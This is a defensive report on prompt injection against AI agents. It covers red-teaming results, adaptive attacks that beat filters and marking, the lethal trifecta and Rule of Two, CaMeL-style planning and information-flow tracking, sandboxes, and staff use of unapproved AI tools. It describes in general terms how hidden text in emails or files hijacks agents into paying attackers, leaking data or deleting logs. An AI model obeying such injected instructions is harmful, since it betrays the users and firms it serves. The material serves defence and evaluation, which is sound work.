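| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% |
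| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the first two defences had held the success rate to as low as 1%, and the reported rate for MetaSecAlign was 2%. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while at least one human contestant succeeded in every scenario.

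Nasr and colleagues describe testing spotlighting with delimiters, a version that Hines and colleagues had already advised against. Random datamarking or encoding might have resisted the attacks better. But one attack that beat Prompt Sandwiching presented the harmful steps as a prerequisite for the user's task, and that trick could work even on a model that correctly identifies where the untrusted text begins and ends.

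The test also helped the program that beat the classifiers by showing it each classifier's confidence score after every attempt. Someone emailing the accountant would not see those scores. An attacker can often get some feedback by subscribing to the same assistant and practising on it, but this is slower. Nasr and colleagues were testing whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort that would take, and they accept that classifiers are useful against unsophisticated attacks. Google and Forcepoint found mostly crude attempts on the public web in early 2026, so a filter that stops only those may still stop most of what a typical office receives.

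CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports a similar result from a larger public contest. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model. Success rates differed sharply between models, and the more capable ones weren't consistently safer. Attacks that worked on a resistant model tended to work on less resistant ones too, but not the other way round. These differences give firms a good reason to compare models' resistance to hijacking before choosing one.

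### Results from 2026

Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection since those studies. In a late 2025 benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, strong attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 on the first attempt 4.7% of the time and within ten attempts 33.6% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting rates of 0.1% and 0.7% for Claude Fable 5.1. The two tests used different attacks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but better training has clearly made many known attacks fail.

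The 2026 version of the benchmark has 37 scenarios in which planted text tries to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data or sending money. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks that had worked against several models in its public contests. Fable 5.1 was weakest when it operated a computer through the screen by clicking and typing. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time in that setting, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when the agent worked through tools. For the accountant's firm, these results favour connecting the assistant to the mailbox as a tool over letting it operate the mail program on screen.

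Other developers' models did worse than Anthropic's, by too wide a margin to be noise. The best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a July score of 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on an earlier set of attacks.

In the same July figures, Claude Opus 5 scored 2.0% within 15 attempts. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8% for it, after the benchmark had grown by nine scenarios and 670 attacks. So even a good score can more than double within a few months because the test has changed.

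Anthropic also reports a harder test, in which Gray Swan trains an attacking program on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then runs it against the newer ones. The program gets 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic ran this test with and without its "probes", which inspect what a tool returns and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction.

| Model | Fixed attacks: success within 15 attempts | Trained attacker: successful attempts | Scenarios broken, no probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
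|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did best of the three on the fixed attacks, yet the trained attacker succeeded against it more than three times as often as against Opus 5. A firm that chose between these two by the fixed-attack results would have picked the weaker one for coding work exposed to a determined attacker. But this attacker had practised on the test scenarios. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't do that, and that every failed attempt raises their risk of detection.

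The probe results are the best recent evidence for screening. The probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 9.26% to 2.05% against Fable 5.1, and from 2.68% to 0.39% against Opus 5. Even with the probes, the attacker succeeded at least once in 11 of the 40 scenarios on Opus 5. Gray Swan had trained the attacker against models that apparently had no probes, so one trained against the probes as well would presumably do better.

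Later releases fit the same pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that the model's results were similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers but did worse than Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark.

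Opus 5 had a 0% attack success rate across 129 browser scenarios, which The Decoder reported under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. "Solved" is too strong, because the result depends on which attacks are chosen and which safeguards are switched on. By September, Anthropic was describing a browser test built on attacks against the older Opus 4.7 that still succeed against newer models running without extra safeguards.

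### What a 1% success rate means over many attempts

Suppose each attack on the accountant's assistant succeeds with probability p, and the outcome of one attempt has no bearing on the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 63% in 100 and more than 99% in 500. Sending 500 emails costs almost nothing. Cutting the success rate per attempt to 0.1% only makes the attacker send about ten times as many emails for the same overall chance.

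Measured results rise more slowly than this. VentureBeat gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, and CAISI repeated five of its attacks 25 times each on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model tested | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
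| Claude Opus 4.6, screen use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average of five tasks | 57% | 25 | Nearly 100% | 80% |

The formula overestimates the risk because p is an average over unequal cases. In CAISI's test, the agent often ran a malicious script when told to, but seldom carried out a long plan to steal files and demand a ransom. Repeating an attack that almost never works adds little risk. In the extreme case, a 1% average could mean that attacks always succeed in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. A hundred attempts at one randomly chosen scenario would then have a 1% chance of at least one success, not 63%, though a firm whose payment process matched the vulnerable scenario would be compromised every time.

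The independence assumption can also understate the risk. It treats the hundredth attempt as no more likely to succeed than the first, although an attacker who sees what failed can write a better email next time. It also treats each victim's risk as unrelated to the others'. If a thousand firms use the same assistant and each faces a 1% risk from a certain email, the assumption predicts about ten victims. But if the email exploits a weakness in the shared model, it may work on nearly all the firms, and the attacker needs to find such an email only once.

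A buyer should therefore ask for the attack success rate over many attempts, broken down by task. CAISI recommends both. The breakdown is needed because an average counts a harmless email to a stranger the same as the theft of a firm's files.

### Whether the official advice on filters conflicts

The joint guidance on agents from May 2026, which the NCSC co-wrote, advises organisations to use filters against prompt injection. Five months earlier, NCSC technical director David C had warned on the agency's blog about deny-lists and about any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection. On a quick reading, the agency seems to recommend a kind of product that he distrusts.

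There is no real conflict, because David C objects to filters that look for known bad phrases and to promises of a complete cure, but accepts products that reduce the risk, provided their makers understand how they do it. He also says that marking outside content can make attacks harder, citing the Microsoft research. By then Nasr and colleagues had shown that determined attackers could beat a form of marking, and he links to their study in the same post. Their finding doesn't contradict his claim, since he says only that marking can make attacks harder.

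The two documents would conflict only if a firm treated a filter as permission to give its assistant more power. Suppose the accountant's firm installs a classifier that blocks 99% of test attacks and then lets the assistant pay invoices unsupervised. It would have followed the joint guidance on filters but ignored David C's main point, that some risk remains whatever product it buys. AI developers say much the same about their own models. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* called injection "far from a solved problem" when Opus 4.5 came out, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI has said it may never be fully solved.

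A firm comparing filters should ask each vendor whether the attackers in its test knew about the filter and could adapt to it, how many attempts they had, and how many genuine emails the filter blocked. A detection rate on a fixed list of attacks doesn't show how well a filter works against attackers who adapt to it. Spotlighting let through 1% of attacks in a test of that kind, but adaptive attackers later raised that to more than 95%.

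## Limiting what a deceived model can do

Filters and training reduce the number of successful injections, but a firm that gives its assistant real powers also has to plan for those that get through. It can use ordinary software to limit the damage when an attacker deceives the model. For example, the supplier's hidden line may convince the accountant's assistant that a bank account has changed, but if the payment software accepts only accounts in the firm's own register, it will not send money to the new one, however the attacker words the email.

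### Three simple rules for an email assistant

David C recommends that while an LLM processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule came out of an online discussion between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison. For example, once an accountant's AI assistant has read a supplier's email, it shouldn't be able to search the accountant's mailbox or pay the firm's invoices, because the supplier can't do either.

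In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named the combination that made EchoLeak possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An email tool alone may provide all three, because it can read a private mailbox, receive messages from anyone, and send messages. Data can also leave in less obvious ways, such as through an image that loads automatically or a link the user clicks.

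Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes that involve no external communication.

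The three rules give different answers for different versions of the accountant's assistant:

| What the assistant does | Privilege drop | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads suppliers' emails, searches the whole mailbox, shows a plain-text summary | No searching after reading a supplier's email | Allowed | Allowed |
| The same, and also deletes emails | No searching or deleting | Allowed | Only with supervision |
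| The same, and also sends email to anyone | No searching, deleting or sending | Avoid | Only with supervision |
| Reads only colleagues' emails, searches the mailbox, sends email | Only what the colleague could do | Allowed | Allowed |
| Answers the firm's public enquiries address, with no private data | No sending in the firm's name | Allowed | Allowed |

The trifecta addresses data theft, so it doesn't cover an attacker who gets the assistant to delete a fraud warning. Neither the trifecta nor the Rule of Two helps much against colleagues, because their text would normally count as trusted under both. Both would have allowed the attack in which an insider got a software-update agent to delete firewall logs. The privilege-drop rule would have stopped it, because the insider had no right to delete the logs himself.

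Privilege drop is the strictest rule and the hardest to follow. Taken literally, it would prevent the assistant from comparing a supplier's email with the firm's internal payment policy, which the supplier can't read. David C gives a milder example, in which an LLM that processes emails from strangers shouldn't have access to privileged tools. The Rule of Two is easier to check because a buyer can usually tell from a product's list of features which of the three properties it has.

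Meta suggests several ways to bring an email assistant within its rule. The assistant could read email only from trusted senders, have no access to sensitive data, or send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. It could also change configuration during a session, for example by researching a supplier on the web and opening the firm's accounts only after the software has permanently switched off the assistant's outside connections.

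### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

These rules apply to a whole session, so they can block a harmless action because of something the agent read an hour earlier. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, makes a separate decision about each action and the data it uses. Suppose the accountant asks her assistant to pay the amount in a supplier's latest email to the supplier's usual account. A privileged model reads her request and the list of available tools, but not the email, and writes a program along these lines:

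```
email   = latest_email("supplier")
amount  = ask_reader("Total due, as a number", email)
account = supplier_register("supplier")
pay(account, amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. On the second line it passes the email to another model, the quarantined one, which has no tools and can only return a value. The hidden text may deceive this model, but the model can't call the payment tool or add a line to the program. The interpreter can also check the form of the answer. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) proposes a similar design in which the interpreter rejects any value that doesn't match the declared format, so a sentence of instructions can't pass as an amount.

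Fixing the program in advance protects the order and choice of actions, but not the values they use. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on an assistant that is answering the attacker's email. Hidden instructions make the assistant gather sensitive information and add it to the reply in invisible characters. The fixed program already includes sending a reply, so it doesn't stop the leak.

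CaMeL's interpreter therefore also labels each value with its sources and who may read it, and anything computed from that value inherits the label. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The firm's policy for payments might require the account number to come from the register but allow the amount to come from an email, up to a limit. Its policy for sending email might require that the recipient already has the right to read all the data used in the message.

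*APEX* (2026) describes a later system built on a similar idea and gives an example in which a user asks an agent to adjust a rent payment according to a landlord's notice. The notice announces a €100 increase, but an attacker has added an instruction to redirect a recurring payment to a different account. The system takes only the amount of the increase from the notice and gets the account from the bank's records, so the rent goes up by €100 and still goes to the landlord. However, the system would presumably have accepted the change if the attacker had altered the €100 to €1,000.

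Tracking is also hard to get right. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two gaps in CaMeL's version. The first appears when a program changes a variable only if a customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips that line, so the interpreter never labels the variable as secret, even though its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. The second is in the loop that retries failed programs, which runs outside the tracked area. Whether the policy blocked an attempt reveals a small fact about the data, and enough retries could reveal a whole secret. An outsider who can only send emails would struggle to exploit either gap, because the model that writes the program doesn't read the emails.

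### What the policy checks cost on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces that CAISI also used. For *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote 97 user tasks across four settings: an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. They paired each task with every attacker's goal in the same setting, which gives 629 security tests. After each run, ordinary code checks the agent's answer and the simulated accounts to see whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was met. The researchers didn't use an LLM as the judge, because an injection that deceived the agent might also deceive the judge.

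Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policy checks on and off. They compared it with Randori, an agent they built on an interpreter whose tracking they proved correct with computer-checked proofs. Some of CaMeL's runs under attack didn't finish, so the last column includes only completed runs.

| System | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
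|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (67%) | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (71%) | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 (75%) | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 (65%) | 0 of 432 |

With its checks turned on, CaMeL failed nearly half the tasks it could complete with them off. The test had only 16 different tasks, so the margins of error are more than 20 percentage points either way, and the researchers were comparing a rival system with their own. But they also cite another team's results on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. With policies on, CaMeL completed 7 of 21 tasks, and that team's own system, TypeGuard, fell from 15 to 8.

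Almost every attack failed even with the checks off. In 97 of the 144 pairs of banking task and attack, the attacker needed a step that would never appear in a program for the user's task, so writing the program first was normally enough to stop the attack. The checks prevented almost half the work and stopped only about 1% of attacks, but AgentDojo probably makes them look worse than they are. Its attackers typically want an additional action, such as a transfer to their own account, while someone who knew the design would try to corrupt a value the program already uses.

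In one of the failures with the checks off, the planning model undid its own protection. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The model wrote a program that could carry out whatever kinds of instruction the file contained, which gave control back to whoever wrote the file.

Randori completed more tasks because its planner can "endorse" certain untrusted values. Before reading anything, the planner can declare that a particular value from a bill may go into a payment. Without endorsement, Randori completed 26 tasks instead of 31 with MiMo-v2.5, and 30 instead of 36 with another model, Qwen3.7-plus. Both of Randori's failures were on a task to pay what a file said to pay, after the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking can't distinguish a forged bill from a real one if the user has asked the agent to pay whatever the bill says, and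 a human clerk could make the same mistake.

AgentDojo may also overstate how well designs that plan in advance perform. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, found that existing benchmarks mostly leave out tasks in which an agent must decide what to do based on what it reads. They built a benchmark with such tasks and tested eight defences. None protected the agent reliably while keeping it useful and fast, and some of those that control an agent's actions used up to three times as much computing as an unprotected agent. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark described in *StepGuard* (2026), includes third-party instructions that the agent should follow.

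### Simpler patterns for narrower jobs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with today's language models. They recommend building agents that can't do arbitrary tasks. Once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful consequences. They describe six patterns, including the one CaMeL uses:

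| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger an action on the list, by way of the user's request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the content of those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a wrong answer about their own document |
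| Dual LLM | A planning model handles untrusted text only through placeholders, while a model without tools reads it | Falsify the text behind a placeholder |
| Code-then-execute | The plan is a full program, as in CaMeL | Falsify values the program uses |
| Context-minimisation | Software removes the user's request from the context before the model writes its reply | Influence the step that ran before the removal |

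Map-reduce suits a lot of office work. If the accountant wants all of this month's invoices sent to a colleague, a separate model can check whether each file is an invoice. Instructions hidden in a malicious file can only cause that file to be included, and its author could have done the same by sending a fake invoice. If a separate model scored each CV, the job candidate who hid text in a CV could improve only that CV's score.

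The researchers expect a fixed plan to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because emails from outside should rarely determine which actions it takes. Garby and colleagues' results broadly support this, since most of the loss of usefulness in their test came from checking the values rather than from the plan itself.

### Agents that work through a screen

AgentDojo gives its agents clearly defined functions such as "send email". An agent that operates a computer through the screen has a harder task because it normally looks at the screen before each click, and the screen mixes the application's buttons with text from strangers.

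In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a complete plan in advance, with branches for whatever might appear. These plans averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls on AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a test of ordinary computer tasks. Attackers could still influence which of the plan's branches the agent followed. For example, if the plan included a step for clicking away cookie notices, an advertisement could imitate one and lead the agent to a malicious site.

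*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) recovered most of the lost performance by planning one action at a time. The software replaces outsiders' text with labelled placeholders. The planner then writes a small program for the next action, which fixes what to ask about the hidden text and how the agent may use the answer. Across 400 web tasks, the agent succeeded 53.55% of the time, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent and 13.17% for the design with complete advance plans. These tests included no attacks, and the case for the system's security is a mathematical argument that assumes the software always correctly identifies which parts of the screen an outsider could have written.

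In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept the approach of writing the complete program in advance and gave the planner a documented list of each website's functions. Their agent, Baya, completed 77.8% of 581 web tasks. An ordinary agent with access to website functions completed 66.7%, and one that used only the browser completed 55.1%. In a separate security test, no attack took over Baya, while 16.2% and 25.5% succeeded against the two ordinary agents. But Baya took about 327 seconds per task, compared with 87 for the ordinary agent with website functions. These results show that security need not reduce the number of tasks completed, at least on sites where someone has prepared the functions by hand.

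### Products that use these ideas

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a kit for building agents, that labels content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and checks the labels before a sensitive tool runs. In Microsoft's example, an attacker uses a bug report to trick an agent into trying to post a file of passwords publicly. The agent can open the file, but the software then blocks the public comment because the agent has read private data.

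Microsoft's *Information-flow control* applies labels to an email assistant, in a case with no attacker. Alex asks the assistant to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has also written. Anything based on both emails may go only to people who could read both:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

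The software therefore won't let the assistant reply to Marco by itself. This prevents a leak, but it may also delay a reply that contains nothing from Priya's email, because the label covers everything the assistant has read. Microsoft has added similar checks to GitHub's command-line coding assistant as an experimental option, but they don't yet cover every tool.

Google's Chrome browser takes a more mixed approach. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) describes a "critic" model, partly inspired by CaMeL, that can veto each action the browsing agent proposes. The critic sees a description of the action but not the web page, so hidden text on the page can't reach it directly, but it is still a model and can make mistakes. Chrome also limits the agent to websites relevant to the task, so text on a shopping page shouldn't be able to send it to the accountant's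 bank. The full design separates sites the agent may only read from sites where it may also click and type, but the first version tracked only the second group. Another check, which uses no model, allows the agent to write web addresses itself only if they are known and public, because an invented address can carry stolen data.

### Sandboxes and closed networks

Coding agents need a different kind of limit because they can run almost any command. In a sandbox, the operating system enforces the limit, so it holds even if the model has been deceived. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes two boundaries for its coding agent, Claude Code, one around files and one around the network.

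The file boundary restricts the agent's commands to files in the folders it needs. It prevents a deceived agent from changing system files or, if the settings also block reading, from copying the developer's keys. The network boundary allows connections only to approved servers, which stops the agent from sending files to an attacker or downloading malware. InfoQ (2025) reports that Anthropic uses both because an agent could send out any secret it can read if there were no network boundary, and could escape the sandbox and gain access to the network if there were no file boundary.

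An administrator can deny connections by default by running the agent in a container, an isolated part of the operating system, with no network access, so that even looking up a website's address fails. Requests can then leave only through a proxy, a program outside the container that forwards them to approved sites. According to Anthropic, containers still share the core of the host's operating system, so a firm that needs stronger isolation may prefer a virtual machine, which simulates a whole computer.

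The network filter in Claude Code's sandbox checks where traffic is going but not what it contains, so data can still leave through an approved site if an attacker can read what the agent posts there. The EchoLeak attack sent data out through an approved Microsoft domain. A short list of approved sites that don't accept uploads from strangers gives much better protection than a long list.

If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, the program by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, according to Anthropic. An administrator can change this setting. The sandbox covers only the commands the agent runs, so a firm that also wants to restrict the agent's built-in and external tools has to put the whole program in a sandbox.

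Neither boundary stops an agent from misusing a tool it is supposed to have. The accountant's assistant can still pay the wrong person if it has a payment tool, even in a perfect sandbox. Sandboxes protect the computer and the data on it, while policies like CaMeL's restrict what the agent does through its tools. An agent that runs code and makes payments needs both.

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode brings outbound controls to an ordinary chat tool. It limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network (Privacy Guides, *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, February 2026). Willison (2026) approves, because the outbound channel is usually the easiest part of his trifecta to remove without making a system much less useful. He adds that the mode's existence implies ChatGPT's normal settings don't reliably stop a determined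 attacker from stealing data. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that even with the mode on, OpenAI doesn't promise that data can't escape, particularly through connected apps.

### False answers, upkeep and lost functions

None of these controls stops a false summary from reaching the accountant. Meta excludes misinformation from its Rule of Two because it considers the consequences less serious, and Chow and colleagues exclude manipulated results from what Baya protects against. But if the accountant reads a false account number and makes the payment herself, the firm loses as much money as if the assistant had paid.

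The best defence is to take the most important facts from a source that outsiders can't write to. If the payment screen fills in account numbers from the firm's register, a false number in a summary does little harm. It can also help to label a number that came from a supplier's email, if the software keeps track of its source. Neither measure helps when a summary leaves out a customer's complaint, so people still have to read the originals of important messages.

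Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. A developer connecting a new set of tools to Microsoft's experimental gateway has to describe each tool's output, write a function that carries labels through it, and write or choose a policy. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, a data source that nobody has labelled counts as trusted and public, so one forgotten label can silently remove the protection. Chow and colleagues had similar trouble with websites. One shop's documentation listed size and colour as optional, but adding clothes to the basket failed without them.

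A tool's maker can do much of this work by writing the labels once for all its customers, as GitHub has begun to do. Microsoft also suggests basing simple policies on the descriptions that many tools already carry. For example, software could allow tools that only read from a closed system and ask a person before using any tool marked as destructive. Those descriptions are only as reliable as whoever wrote them, so a firm should still write its own policies for the few tools that can pay, send, delete or share. For everything else, treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, and Microsoft says it is considering this change.

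The most serious objection is that restrictions remove functions people want. A system that fixes its plan in advance can't carry out a request to open the boss's email and follow the instructions in it. The Next Web reports that Lockdown Mode removes most of ChatGPT's ability to act as an agent, and OpenAI says most users don't need the mode. If the restrictions interfere with ordinary work, staff may turn them off or use another tool.

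Better engineering can recover much of this loss. With its checks on, Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without checks. Secure-CUA avoided most of the loss that comes from planning every step in advance, although its researchers reported no attack tests. A firm can also reserve the strictest settings for people who handle money or confidential files, or split the work between two assistants. One reads outside email but can't act, and the other makes payments but reads only the firm's own records. The accountant then checks each invoice and passes the amount from one to the other. This takes her longer than letting a single assistant do everything, but it leaves a supplier's hidden text with no direct route to the payment tool.

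## How staff use unapproved AI tools and what leaves the organisation

If the accountant finds her firm's assistant too restricted, she can open a chatbot in another browser tab and paste a supplier's email into it. The firm's filters and payment rules don't apply there, and the firm may never find out. This is shadow AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC regards it as a form of shadow IT. *Spotlight on shadow IT*, an NCSC post by Simon B, defines shadow IT as unknown IT assets that people in an organisation use for business, and includes company data in someone's personal cloud account.

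Security teams sometimes know about the unapproved tools staff use. A team may see half the sales department visiting ChatGPT every day but not have decided whether to allow it. Surveys usually count this as shadow AI, so a high figure doesn't necessarily mean that employers are unaware of the use.

Approving an AI tool doesn't settle which data staff may put into it, and the best-known early leak involved a permitted tool. In spring 2023, the Korean press reported that staff in Samsung's semiconductor business had entered confidential material into ChatGPT three times within about three weeks of the company permitting its use. Two of them pasted in source code, and another entered a meeting transcript to generate minutes. Samsung soon banned generative AI tools from company devices.

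### What leaves by each route

When an employee pastes text or attaches files to a consumer chatbot, the provider receives a copy and normally keeps it in her chat history. The NCSC warns that a consumer service may store or retain the information, or use it to improve the service. An employee can switch off training so that the provider doesn't use the conversation to improve its models, but the provider usually still stores the text for as long as its terms allow. With a business licence, a contract can set how the provider handles the data, instead of leaving this to the employee's settings. DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22* mentions legally binding commitments that the provider will not train on the customer's data. An employer has no such commitment when an employee uses a consumer account.

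Some of the best evidence on what people send comes from data-loss prevention software, which watches work computers for sensitive data going where it shouldn't. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers 858,440 such events involving generative AI tools. Source code was the most common data type by a large margin, followed by images and other structured data. Research and technical documents appeared in 3.2% of events. These figures cover only what the software caught. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) notes that older products look for known patterns, so they can miss information that an employee spreads over a long conversation.

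Security expertise doesn't prevent such mistakes. Akamai retells a case from early 2026 in which a US official put internal documents from CISA, one of the agencies behind the joint guidance on agents, into a public AI service. The documents were sensitive but not classified, and no attacker was involved.

The accountant might instead use a service her firm has approved but log in with a personal account. The same provider receives the text, but under consumer terms, and she can still open the conversation after she leaves the firm. Her employer can't search or delete it. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) points out that this matters in a lawsuit, because a legal hold (an instruction to preserve evidence) can't cover a system the employer doesn't know about.

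Akamai reports that 47% of AI conversations at work took place under personal identities, based on records from LayerX, a browser security company it recently bought. The share was above 60% for ChatGPT but 9% for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which employers normally license. People using a work email address with a personal plan accounted for 14.4% of the conversations under corporate identities, or about 7.6% of all conversations. In total, roughly 55% of conversations took place outside a company-managed licence. Akamai says the data from those work-email accounts on personal plans went into model training, but that doesn't follow from the type of plan, because many consumer services let users opt out.

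Browser extensions can collect data without anyone pasting it. Suppose the accountant installs one that summarises web pages, and she then opens the firm's payroll system. The extension may send the page to its maker, which may pass it to another company that runs the model. Her chatbot's training settings don't affect this, because the extension's maker sets its own terms. Verizon found that at the average company, more than 15% of users had unauthorised AI extensions in their browsers.

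The permissions that AI extensions request make the problem worse. In LayerX's records, 73% of these extensions requested high or critical permissions. About 18% requested access to cookies, compared with 7% of all extensions. Websites use cookies to keep people logged in, so a malicious extension that copies one may be able to enter an account without the password.

A meeting transcriber records what everyone says, including clients who did not choose it. The audio, the transcript and usually the participants' names go to the vendor, and the employee who added the transcriber to the meeting may hold the only account that can delete them. The settings that matter most are whether it automatically joins every meeting in the calendar, who receives the summary and how long the vendor keeps the recording, and turning off AI training changes none of these.

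Suppliers can also add AI features to software the firm approved years ago, and staff start using them before anyone has assessed them. This often changes less than the other routes, because the supplier already holds the data under a contract. But the supplier may now send text to another company's model, and a feature that searches many files can bring together material that was stored separately. An administrator can often switch the feature off. The contract determines whether the data can be used for training and how long it is kept, but a contract that predates the feature may not mention either.

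### Why an installed agent exposes more than pasted text

When the accountant pastes an email, she chooses one message and sends it once. If she connects an agent to her mailbox, she gives it an OAuth token that may let it read every message she can read, including future ones. The access continues until the token expires or someone revokes it, and the firm is unlikely to revoke a token it doesn't know about. The agent may also be able to send and delete messages.

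OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, shows how wide this access can be. It runs on the user's own computer, and Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) describes it as able to run terminal commands, open files, move data between applications and keep a long-term memory. Whatever the agent reads still goes to the model's provider, unless the model also runs on that computer. The agent's memory and credentials may stay on the employee's computer, where the provider's retention settings don't apply.

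Okta asks readers to imagine OpenClaw running on employees' machines "for nefarious purposes" and calls the scenario "all too real" for many organisations. Its evidence is that 58% of executives reported an AI-related security issue or close call in the previous 12 months. But the survey question covered every kind of AI-related issue, so the figure doesn't measure how much harm OpenClaw or any other agent did.

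AI tools can also expose the credentials they store. LayerX showed that a malicious add-on for Cursor, an AI coding assistant, could read API keys from a database on the developer's computer and send them to an attacker. According to Akamai, Cursor kept the keys there with little or no protection. The attacker could then use the developer's paid AI services and possibly reach connected systems.

City AM's *Controlling the sprawl of shadow AI*, an article that promotes Okta's products, argues that the damage from unapproved software is contained, unlike the damage from an agent connected to many systems. This understates the risk of ordinary software, which can also steal passwords and spread. A better distinction is that an agent can do damage without any malicious code, either as a confused deputy or by misunderstanding its user.

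Nobody seems to have a good count of staff-installed agents. *Shadow AI Statistics*, by the security vendor BlackFog, reports that 51% of employees had connected AI tools to other work systems without IT approval, but these tools could be anything from a calendar plug-in to an agent with full control of a computer. In Okta's survey, 16% of workers had shared login credentials or passwords with an AI tool in the previous six months. Among users of unapproved tools, the share was over 20%.

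### Why staff do it

Most people who use unapproved tools seem to know that they need approval. Only 6% of those in Okta's survey said they did so because they were unaware of this. More common reasons were that using their own account was easier (80%), that their team already used the tool and considered it normal (78%), that the approval process was too slow or difficult (57%), and that the approved tools didn't meet their needs (49%).

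Habit was also the most common reason for using consumer tools in Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*. Of the employees surveyed, 41% said they chose these tools because they were used to them at home, while 28% said their company provided no approved option. Providing an approved tool would therefore remove one reason, but many people would still prefer the one they know. Only 32% were concerned about the privacy of company or customer data they put into consumer tools.

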